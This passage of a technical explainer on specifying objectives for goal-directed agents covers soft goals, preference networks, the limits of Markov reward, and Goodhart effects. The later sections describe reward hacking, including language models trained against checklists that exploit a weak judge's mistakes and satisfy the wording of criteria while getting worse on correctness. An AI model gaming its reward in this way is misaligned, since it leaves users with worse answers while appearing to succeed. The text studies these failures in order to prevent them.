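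The sum assumes that a pair of shoes is worth as much as a window. The worst-off rule assumes that the two numbers are comparable, and that any gain for the goal that is behind, however small, justifies any loss for the other. It therefore ranks R above Q, even though R has only one more pair of polished shoes and three fewer windows. The product depends on proportional changes. Moving from Q to R cuts the windows by 43 per cent and adds only 33 per cent to the shoes, so the product falls.

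If the designer counts single shoes, the numbers in the shoe column double. The best option then changes to Q under both the sum and the worst-off rule, and remains Q under the product. As Fan and colleagues point out, rescaling one of the quantities never changes which option has the highest product, so a designer doesn't have to find a common unit. Using the product still involves a judgement about priorities, because it treats a 10 per cent gain as equally important for every goal, whereas a user with a window cleaner coming tomorrow may care only about the shoes.

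Both rules can fail to distinguish between options when each goal is either achieved or not. In the household example, no feasible schedule achieves all five goals, so the worst-off goal always scores 0 and so does the product. All 22 feasible combinations tie, including doing nothing. Fan and colleagues describe a version of the worst-off rule that then maximises the next smallest score, and so on. With scores of 0 and 1, this minimises the number of zeros and therefore maximises the number of goals achieved, so the robot again skips dinner.

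When outcomes are uncertain, the designer must also decide whether to balance each run or only the average. Fan and colleagues describe an agent that helps one of two users completely and the other not at all, chosen by a coin toss. The average looks perfectly balanced, but the product of the two users' results is 0 in every run. They therefore score each run separately and average the scores. This is harder to compute, and they proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best product in every case.

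### When users want balance

Sometimes the user wants goals finished together. A cook wants the roast and the potatoes ready at the same time, because potatoes that finish 45 minutes early will be cold. Low variance is then close to what the user wants, provided the agent also serves the meal on time. Balance is also reasonable if the goals belong to people with similar claims, or if early progress on each goal is worth more than later progress. A student with two exams tomorrow will probably gain more from an hour on each subject than from two hours on one.

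Working on all the goals at an even pace is a poor choice when the user can benefit from each goal as soon as it is finished, or when something else depends on one of them. It can also slow the work down. *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2015) found that, among Italian judges with equal workloads, those who juggled more trials at once took longer to complete their cases. An earlier paper on these judges, *Don't Spread Yourself Too Thin*, used the lottery that assigns cases to separate the effect of juggling from differences between the judges. Software may be able to switch between goals with almost no delay, but a robot loses time if it has to walk between the attic and the garden.

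*Robust execution of belief-desire-intention-based agent programs* (Yao, 2017) describes a later scheduler that lets developers choose which criteria to prioritise. A developer can reasonably choose even progress across goals for a lift, knowing that the goals will be to serve passengers, but is unlikely to know that a particular user needs the dishes by 9:30.

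## Weights, conditions and deadlines in a fixed objective

The designer could try to prevent these failures by writing a better objective. For the household robot, this could mean making dinner worth more than the post, valuing a laid table only if there is dinner, and setting a deadline for the clean plates. Researchers in planning and decision theory have worked on such objectives for decades. Their languages for specifying objectives differ mainly in what they can express and how much someone has to write down.

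### More goals than resources

Space telescopes such as Hubble get far more requests for observations than they can carry out, and geologists want a Mars rover to visit more rocks than it has the energy to reach. In *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (2004), Smith pointed out that planning systems generally couldn't handle such problems, because they were designed to achieve every goal and failed if they couldn't. Smith proposed giving each goal a value and looking for the most valuable set that the resources allow.

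A satellite that can turn easily between targets can plan reasonably well by going through its goals from most to least important and adding each one that still fits. A rover is harder to plan for, because the energy it needs to reach a rock depends on where it has just been. In one of Smith's examples, a rover has eight units of energy and could photograph two rocks. Driving to either rock from the start takes four units, driving between them takes two, and each photograph takes one. The rover can therefore photograph both rocks, using 4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8 units. Estimating each rock separately from the start gives five units per rock, which would suggest that the rover has enough energy for only one.

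A goal can also be achievable but not worth the trouble. The planners that van den Briel and colleagues (2004) developed in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* maximise the net benefit, which is

(total value of the goals achieved) − (total cost of the actions taken).

Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, explain that Smith's approach emphasises agents that cannot achieve every goal, whereas net benefit also covers agents that could achieve every goal but shouldn't. Suppose each minute of the robot's work costs its user 0.12 in electricity and noise, on the same scale as the values of the chores. Vacuuming costs 2.4 and is worth 2, and sorting the post costs 1.2 and is worth 1. Even with all 95 minutes available, a robot that maximises net benefit leaves both chores undone, while one that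 maximises the number of goals achieved does them.

Planning researchers call goals of this kind soft goals, because a plan may leave them unachieved at some loss to the user.

### Turning soft goals into costs

Keyder and Geffner (2009) proved in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* that an ordinary planner, which looks for the lowest-cost way to achieve every goal it has, can handle soft goals if the designer first translates the problem. The designer therefore doesn't need a special planner that chooses which goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them.

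The translation gives each soft goal a dummy goal that the planner must achieve. Once the real plan has ended, the planner can do this in one of two ways. The action "collect" is free but is available only if the plan has achieved the soft goal. The action "forgo" is available only if the plan hasn't achieved it, and costs exactly what the goal is worth. The cost of a translated plan is therefore

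cost of the real actions + value of the goals forgone
= cost of the real actions + value of all the goals − value of the goals achieved
= value of all the goals − net benefit.

The total value of all the goals is the same for every plan, so the translated plan with the lowest total penalty has the highest net benefit. The translation also preserves the ranking of all the other plans. The weights given earlier for the robot's chores (10 for dinner, 1 for the post and 2 for each of the others) total 17. With an hour available and no penalty for the robot's work, doing dinner, the table and the post forgoes goals worth 4, while doing the four small chores forgoes dinner, worth 10. The planner therefore chooses the plan that includes dinner.

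Keyder and Geffner tried this on problems mostly from a 2008 international planning competition. Among planners that guarantee the best plan, the most successful one built for soft goals solved 71 of 180 problems, and the most successful ordinary planner solved 78 of the translated versions. Among planners without that guarantee, an ordinary planner called LAMA found the best plan or tied for it on 97 of 110 problems, compared with 34 for the best soft-goal planner. Benton and colleagues, however, had found that their own software did better when it handled soft goals directly. Keyder and Geffner attribute that result partly to a poor cost estimate, which led the version that used translation to skip every soft goal.

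### A laid table without dinner

So far, each goal has had its own weight, and a plan's score has been the sum of the weights of the goals it achieves. No such weights can express the household user's attitude to the table. We write w(D) for the weight of dinner and w(T) for the weight of the table.

1. The user prefers dinner with a laid table to dinner alone, so w(D) + w(T) > w(D), and therefore w(T) > 0.
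2. The user is indifferent between a laid table without dinner and nothing at all, so w(T) = 0.

The table's weight can't be both positive and zero. Rescaling the total in a way that keeps higher totals higher doesn't help, because the argument depends only on the ranking of the outcomes, which stays the same.

Giving the table a small weight is not close enough to exact indifference. The next table shows why by comparing two situations on a dry day, one with the usual hour and one with only 35 minutes, when dinner is impossible. The user's values are in brackets.

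| Time | Best for the user | Rival that takes as long | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Dinner, table, post (13) | Dinner, vacuuming (12) | table + post > vacuuming |
| 35 minutes | Watering, vacuuming (4) | Table, watering, post (3) | vacuuming > table + post |

No weights satisfy both conditions, so with any weights the robot will choose badly in at least one of the two situations or have to break a tie. With the weights used above, it chooses correctly when it has an hour. When it has 35 minutes, it lays the table for a meal nobody has cooked, and the user loses a quarter of the possible improvement.

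The designer can fix this by giving combinations of goals their own weights. The score of a plan is then the sum of the weights of all the combinations it completes, where a single goal counts as a combination of one. The weight of a combination is its value to the user minus the weights of all the smaller combinations inside it. The table alone gets 0, dinner alone gets 10, and the pair gets 12 − 10 − 0 = 2. These weights can reproduce any utility function that depends only on which goals the agent achieves, if achieving none of them has a value of zero.

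Planners can handle such weights, since Keyder and Geffner extended their translation to combinations of conditions and to negative values. A negative weight fits the case of the traveller who asked for seats on two trains. If a seat on either train is worth 50, having both gets an extra weight of −50, which keeps the total at 50 because the second seat adds nothing. The planner counts the fares as costs.

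The difficulty is that n goals need 2ⁿ − 1 weights, one for each combination. That is 31 weights for five goals, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. On a dry day, only five of the household robot's 31 weights differ from zero (dinner, watering, vacuuming, the post, and dinner with the table), but somebody has to know that the other 26 are zero. The weather isn't one of the goals, so handling rain requires either a second set of weights or a rule that changes the weight of watering.

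### When separate weights are enough

A designer can safely use one weight per goal if the user's preferences are additively independent. This means that the user's preferences between gambles depend only on each goal's own chance of being achieved, not on which goals tend to be achieved together. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) takes this condition from a 1976 decision theory textbook by Keeney and Raiffa.

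One gamble on dinner and the table gives the user an even chance of getting both or neither. Another gives an even chance of getting only dinner or only the table. Each goal has a 50 per cent chance in either gamble, so a user with additively independent preferences would be indifferent between them. The household user prefers the first, because it is worth 6 on average and the second is worth 5. The same test with the vacuuming and the post gives 1.5 for both gambles, so those two goals can have separate weights.

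A weaker condition, mutual utility independence, allows the values of goals to be multiplied as well as added. It requires that the user's preferences between gambles on any group of goals stay the same however far the agent has achieved the others. Haddawy and Hanks build their model on this condition. It also rules out treating dinner and the table as separate goals, because the user wants the table laid if there is dinner and is indifferent to it if there isn't.

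Their solution is to merge goals whose values interact. In their example, a truck has to be fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m. Doing one is of little use without the other, so they treat the two as parts of a single goal. The robot's designer could likewise replace two goals with one, "dinner at a laid table", worth 12 for both dinner and the table, 10 for dinner alone and 0 for the table alone. The designer can then value this goal and the other three separately, which avoids most of the 31 weights, but has to find out which goals to merge.

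This kind of interaction is easy to confuse with a practical conflict. Haddawy and Hanks describe a truck that should be both clean and at the depot by noon, when the only road there is muddy. There may be no plan that achieves both, but that doesn't affect whether a clean truck is worth the same wherever it is. Similarly, dinner and watering compete for the robot's time, but neither changes the value of the other.

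### Deadlines and half-finished work

Haddawy and Hanks also wanted an alternative to goals that an agent either achieves by the end or fails. In the proceedings of three planning conferences in the 1990s, they found 67 papers that presented algorithms and defined success clearly, and 55 of those used all-or-nothing goals. Their model gives each goal a utility function with two parts, one for how much of the goal the agent achieves and one for when. The first part can express that three tons of rock are better than two and that less than two is useless. It would also let the household user value each clean room instead of the whole floor.

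For the second part, the designer specifies when achieving the goal starts to have value, when it stops having any, and how the value changes in between. In one of their examples, a warehouse wants as many tomatoes as possible between 8 a.m. and midnight, and a truck can deliver at most ten tons an hour. The value of the whole day's deliveries is

k₀u(a₀) + k₁u(a₁) + … + k₁₆u(a₁₆),

where aᵢ is the amount delivered i hours after 8 a.m., u gives the value of that amount, and kᵢ is the weight of that hour. The warehouse doesn't mind when deliveries arrive during the morning, so the five weights from 8 a.m. to noon are all 0.1. They drop to about 0.077 at 1 p.m. and then fall evenly to 0.006 at midnight. Steady deliveries up to noon are worth as much in total as equally steady deliveries afterwards.

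A time profile also solves the problem of the breakfast dishes. Suppose clean plates are worth 4 until 9:30, after which their value falls steadily to zero at 10:30, while a clean floor is worth 2 all morning. The schedule that finishes the dishes at 9:30 and the vacuuming at 10:30 scores 6. The "fairer" schedule finishes the dishes at 10:15, when they are worth only 1, and scores 3. The robot now does the dishes first, but only because somebody specified the times and how the value falls between them.

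An arbitrary formula for the value of a trajectory could express all this and more, but would make planning harder. If the planner can't break the formula into parts, it has to complete every plan before comparing them. When each goal has its own utility function, the planner can calculate the most that a partial plan could still score on each goal, and discard the plan early if that isn't enough. The independence conditions therefore reduce the amount of computation as well as the number of questions.

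### Conditions without numbers

Many users would rather state their preferences than put numbers on them, and goals in the all-else-equal sense described earlier require no numbers. Wellman and Doyle suggest several ways to handle a preference that depends on circumstances, such as wearing a raincoat. The designer can write the condition into the goal ("if I am out in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat"), apply the goal only to situations with rain, or replace the goal with what the person really wants, which is to be dry. For the robot, "garden watered" could become "the plants have had water today", which rain can achieve without any work by the robot. Replacing the goal can remove the condition altogether, but the designer first has to ask why the user wanted the garden watered.

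A more systematic method is the conditional preference network, or CP-net, which Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) present in *CP-nets*. For each feature of the outcome, the user names the other features that affect their preference about it. The user then states an order of preference for every combination of those other features, with everything else equal. In one example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup. Those three statements rank all four meals:

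1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

The diner never compared the second meal with the third directly. Their order follows from the diner's preference for fish soup when the wine stays the same. In the network, the right soup therefore matters more than the right wine, and a user might not notice that their stated preferences imply this.

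The household user could describe all five chores in seven statements, with one each for dinner, the vacuuming and the post, two for the table (with and without dinner) and two for watering (in dry weather and in rain). The number grows quickly only if one preference depends on many features, since a preference that depends on k yes-or-no features needs 2ᵏ statements. But the network, like the plain list of goals, doesn't specify whether the user would rather have the vacuuming done or the table laid and the post sorted. As Boutilier and colleagues note, statements about independent features imply nothing about trade-offs between them.

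Using a network can also take a lot of computation. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), some questions about a CP-net, such as which outcome is best overall, take time proportional to the network's size if no feature depends on itself through a loop. Deciding whether one outcome is better than another is NP-hard even without loops, so no known method is fast in every case. An agent without enough time to achieve the best outcome has to make these harder comparisons between the outcomes it can still achieve.

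Preferences can also go directly into a BDI program. *Preference-based reasoning in BDI agent systems* (Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that books holidays. With five places to stay and six ways to travel, it has 30 combinations before it checks availability. A user can tell it to keep the hotel cost down, or to choose a certain airline if the hotel has five stars. These are preferences and not goals, because the user would rather fly with a different airline than stay at home.

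The programmer labels each plan with its cost and relevant effects, such as the class of hotel. The system passes these labels up the goal-plan tree, so that the top of the tree has a summary of everything that could result. The user states preferences in terms of this summary and doesn't need to know how the plans work. At each choice, the agent considers what each plan could still lead to and picks the one that best fits the user's preferences. The agent also uses these preferences to order subgoals. For example, if the user wants to go by train and spend the savings on a better hotel, the agent has to book the train first.

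This lets the same program behave differently for different users, but it requires labelling the plans. The method helps the agent decide how to achieve a goal, so the robot's user could ask for curry instead of a roast. But Visser and colleagues deal only with choices inside a goal-plan tree, so their method doesn't determine whether the robot should give up dinner or the vacuuming. The user also has to state the preferences before the agent starts.

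### Strict priorities

A strict priority order settles conflicts, and the user only has to rank the goals. The agent first does as well as it can on the top goal. It uses the second goal only to choose between plans that are equally good on the first, and so on down the list.

If each goal is either achieved or not, and the agent knows what its plans will lead to, a strict order of the five chores gives the same result as weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, because each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined. A strict order is therefore a special case of separate weights, so the argument about the table and the post applies to it too, and it can't make the right choice both in the hour and in 35 minutes.

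Strict priority orders lead to more extreme choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot has 20 spare minutes to either vacuum or watch the oven, and watching the oven would raise the chance of a successful dinner from 98 to 99 per cent. If dinner ranks strictly first, the robot watches the oven, and it would do the same for a gain of a thousandth of a percentage point, which few users intend when they say that dinner matters most.

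Agents built on language models can take a priority order as a written instruction. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tested this on 47 planning tasks for nine invented users, each with several roles whose demands could conflict, such as work and family. The instruction ranked the roles and told the model to resolve conflicts by that ranking without breaking any hard constraint. Removing the instruction lowered the score for following the user's preferences by up to 0.209 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the model had the instruction, sorting the preferences by role made no measurable difference. GPT-4o scored 0.793 with sorted preferences and 0.788 with a single unsorted profile.

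GPT-4o also scored the plans, including its own. A second scorer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave scores 0.184 lower on average but ranked the ways of presenting the preferences in the same order. The experiment is good evidence that a rule for resolving conflicts is worth writing down. It doesn't show that real users could write one, because the benchmark supplied the invented users' priorities.

### What a single reward can express

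In reinforcement learning, the designer expresses the objective as a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step. The agent tries to learn a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. The standard reward is Markov, meaning that it depends on the current situation and action but not on anything earlier.

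Conditions are hard to express with such a reward, for much the same reason as with separate weights. Suppose a robot lays two places with red or white napkins, and the user wants them to match but doesn't mind which colour. The robot's description of its situation includes only which place it is laying. Let r₁ and w₁ be the rewards for a red and a white napkin at the first place, and r₂ and w₂ the rewards at the second.

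| Layout | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Both red | r₁ + r₂ |
| Both white | w₁ + w₂ |
| Red, then white | r₁ + w₂ |
| White, then red | w₁ + r₂ |

The two matching layouts together earn r₁ + r₂ + w₁ + w₂, and so do the two mixed ones. The matching layouts therefore cannot both earn more than each of the mixed ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks of this kind cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but can choose which. They also designed an efficient algorithm that takes a model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments and found some inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tried. The designer also has to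 know where the agent will work, because a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward suits both.

Some of the counterexamples depend on what counts as a preference. In one, two policies differ only in a situation that the agent never reaches, but the designer wants one to score higher. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) compares policies by the outcomes they produce, and by that standard neither is better. The napkin example is more serious because the user can see the difference.

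In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) considered agents with several rewards, such as one for each goal. They proved that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same way as a rule for combining those rewards only if the rule is a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes strict priorities, maximising the lowest reward, and counting how many targets a policy meets on average.

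Skalse and Abate's result is about ranking every policy. If the designer only wants one policy to rank best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation, some Markov reward will rank it best. They ask for the full ranking because agents in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the policies they do find.

They also discuss instructions about what an agent could do, as opposed to what it does. For example, a user might well tell a robot with a limited battery, "Always be able to get back to where you started." In a known building, a designer could list every position from which the robot can still return and penalise all the others. But generally no Markov reward captures such an instruction in every environment.

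Designers can get around most of these limits. If the robot's description of its situation includes the colour of the first napkin, the designer can reward a match. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that several rewards used together can pick out any set of acceptable policies, apart from degenerate cases, as long as the policies don't involve chance. Skalse and Abate point to existing learning algorithms for strict priorities and for maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold. The tree-search schedulers described earlier don't have this problem, because they score a whole simulated trajectory at the end, and that score can depend on any combination of features in the performance vector.

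### The right form and the right contents

A designer who knows the household user's priorities can therefore write them down. A weight for dinner and the table together covers one condition, a rule about rain covers the other, and time profiles can handle any deadlines. An existing planner can then search for the best plan, but none of these tools supplies the priorities. Keyder and Geffner's translation, for example, keeps the ranking that the weights imply, so a planner that uses it will reproduce any mistake in the weights.

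The weights don't always need to be accurate. The true value of dinner alone is 10, but if the objective has a separate weight for dinner and the table together, the robot chooses correctly in the hour on a dry day as long as its weight for dinner alone is above 2. Without that extra weight, the figure must be above 4, so the better form of objective leaves more room for error. Other choices leave less room. If the designer gives vacuuming a weight of 4 instead of 2, the robot vacuums when it should lay the table and sort the post.

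Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, list three conditions for reducing several objectives to one in advance. A function must capture the user's exact preferences over every possible outcome, the designer must know that function beforehand, and the resulting problem must remain solvable. Richer languages and better planners help with the first and third conditions, but the designer still has to find out what the user prefers, and the user may be unable to say. In the paper's example, a seriously ill patient would find it very hard to state every trade-off between the chance of a cure and the side effects of treatment.

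## What happens when a proxy is optimised harder

A proxy that serves the user well while the agent is weak can serve them badly once the agent improves. Suppose a robot can do more chores in an evening by hurrying, but then does each one less well. If it does n chores, each is worth 10 − n to the user, for a total of n(10 − n).

| Chores done | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
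| Total value | 16 | 25 | 16 | 0 | −24 |

Above ten chores, the robot rushes so much that each chore does more harm than good. For example, it breaks the plates it is washing.

Suppose a robot maximises the number of chores it does. A slow robot that can manage at most five does five, which is what the user would choose. A designer who tested this robot would see the number of chores and their value rise together. A faster robot that can manage twelve does twelve, and the user would have been better off without the robot. The utility lost by maximising the proxy, U(*b*) − U(*a*), has gone from 0 to 25 − (−24) = 49. The objective is the same, but the faster robot has more trajectories to choose from.

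More training or a longer search can have the same effect as a faster robot because they let an agent reach higher proxy scores. Goodhart's law is the general pattern that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Machine learning researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its proxy score while doing worse at what the designer wanted.

### What the proxy leaves out

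In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimising a proxy harder is bound to leave the user worse off. In their model, the user cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the agent can't keep raising all of them. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

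If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

How much this hurts the user depends on how low the attributes left out of the proxy can go. Suppose a robot divides its effort between the floors (x) and the garden (y), where 0 is an ordinary standard for each and x + y can't exceed 0. The user's utility is 10 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, and the proxy is x alone.

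| Floors (x) | −3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden (y) | 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −5 |
| Utility | 1.9 | 7.5 | 8 | 1.9 | −22.0 |

At first the user gains, because the floors are in bad condition and the garden can spare the effort. Past the balance point, each further shift of effort away from the garden doubles the penalty there and barely helps indoors.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited losses. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, meaning it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, states that are extreme enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. If this holds, an agent optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will end up at or below any given level of utility, however low, provided the omitted attribute can fall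 far enough. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that an agent can optimise to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. For example, if the user's utility were simply x + y, the robot could move effort from the garden to the floors forever without making the user worse off.

Three assumptions together guarantee compactness. The benefit of each attribute per unit of resource must shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. Utility and resource use must both be sums over the attributes. The resources needed per unit increase in an attribute must never drop below some positive amount. The floors and garden satisfy all three.

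A finite list of goals doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Each of the five household chores is either done or not, the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best feasible one 13, so the user can lose at most 13 on these chores under any proxy. The goal count also includes every goal on the list, and its mistakes about them come from ignoring their values and conditions. The theorem is relevant to the things the user cares about that aren't on the list, such as unbroken plates and the electricity bill. Some of these can get much worse, and an agent that can achieve one more goal by sacrificing them has a reason to do so.

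### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a user who can replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this doesn't help. Before the user can react, the robot might ruin an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

The result changes if the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. The user should then build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. Utility rises whenever the proxy does, as long as the robot moves only a short way before the next review. In the example, the user would start with the floors, which are at −3, as the proxy and stop the robot when the floors and garden are equal in value. This raises utility from 1.9 to 8.

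Another remedy is to have the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that each gain in the proxy is a real gain. If the user also updates the proxy regularly, and each proxy covers the attributes with the most and the least benefit per unit of resource, the process converges to the best possible state. This result requires some smoothness and curvature assumptions about utility and resources. In practice, though, a robot can't easily protect many attributes that nobody has written down. Updating the proxy is easier for the user, who needs to know only what matters most at the moment, but it works only if the robot is slow enough to supervise and doesn't interfere with the user's ability to correct it.

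### When a higher proxy score can never hurt

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher on the proxy than another policy but has a lower true reward. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy score can never lower the true reward, however hard the proxy is optimised.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, and the proxy is the number of clean rooms. Any two rooms are worth more than any one, so this proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

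The same reasoning gives a simple test for a goal count, if each goal's value doesn't depend on the others and the agent can achieve any combination. A larger set of goals must never be worth less than a smaller one. With five goals, we only need to check that the three least valuable are together worth at least as much as the two most valuable. The household goals clearly fail, even if we count the table as worth 2 whether or not there is dinner, because the three least valuable are worth 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the two most valuable are worth 10 + 2 = 12.

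Passing this test isn't enough if the agent can leave things to chance. Return to the values of 1, 1.5 and 2, and compare two policies:

- Clean only the kitchen, which gives 1 room and a value of 2.
- Clean the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise do nothing, which gives 1.2 rooms and a value of 1.5 on average.

The second policy scores higher on the proxy, but the user prefers the first. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Across all policies, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

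Their theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions and a Markov reward. They also proved the more hopeful result that, for any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a copy of the true ranking. This second theorem can apply to an agent that has a finite list of goals and never randomises. When it does, a safe proxy that differs from the user's ranking exists, but it may be no simpler than that ranking and look nothing like a goal count. To find it, the designer needs to know a lot about the user's priorities.

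Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because one badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no agent would move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) has a looser definition, which starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. If the base policy is to do two hurried chores, worth 16 to the user, a robot that does six is not hacking, because six are worth 24. It starts hacking at nine chores, which are worth only 9. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its method of correcting rewards can rule out hacking relative to a reference policy.

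### Over-optimised reward models

Researchers have used language models to measure how far a proxy can be trusted. Companies often train these models against a reward model, a second network that has learned from comparisons which of two answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose score they treated as the true one and could check as often as they liked. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies.

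One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score R followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual answers (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 10 and β = 1, this is the formula for the hurried chores. Gao and colleagues settled on it using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

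Optimising an inaccurate proxy harder doesn't always lower the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true score 2 points above average, and one that scores 8 points above has an expected true score 4 points above. Optimising harder still raises the expected true score, but only by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall they observed in the true score requires something more, such as noise with a different distribution or flaws that the optimiser can exploit.

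Later work extended the finding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the designer allows, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

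√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises this limit slowly. When data is the constraint, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion, for example.

The derivation treats the true scores of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, a curve in log M for 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in M for 57.1 per cent. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the peak score's slow growth than for the exact formula.

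### Training on checklists

The goal count has a close relative in the training of language models. For tasks without a single correct answer, such as medical advice, developers write a checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. A second language model acts as judge and marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). If s_k is the mark for criterion k and w_k is its weight, the reward is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ).

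When all criteria have equal weight, the reward is the share of criteria met, or the number of goals achieved divided by the total number of goals. The training algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished mistakes by the judge from gaps in the checklist. To find the judge's mistakes, they compared its marks with those of three stronger models. With a weak judge on medical prompts, all three models rejected 39 per cent of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65 per cent later. The weak judge would, for example, give full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger judge, the share rejected by all three stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

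*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise, and treats hacking as growth in the bias during training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as answers that satisfy the literal wording of a criterion but violate its meaning.

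A better judge doesn't make up for what the checklist leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the checklist. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained one for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The checklists gave 90.2 per cent of their weight to things an answer should contain and 8.6 per cent to correctness or things to avoid. This is much like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with the reader's attention as the limited resource and conciseness as one of the omitted attributes.

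How the reward combines the criteria also matters. Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted criteria, six of them urgent, and one of the urgent ones is to tell the user to call an ambulance. An answer that omits this but meets the other nine scores 0.9, while an answer that meets only the six urgent criteria scores 0.6. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping criteria so that each group counts only if the answer meets all of it. If the six urgent criteria form one group and the other four form another, the first answer drops to 0.4 and the second still scores 0.6.

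The experiments behind this proposal trained a small model on medical checklists. A language model scored the small model on coverage, using detailed checklists like those in training, and on appropriateness, using criteria that doctors had written and that were not part of training.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
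| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
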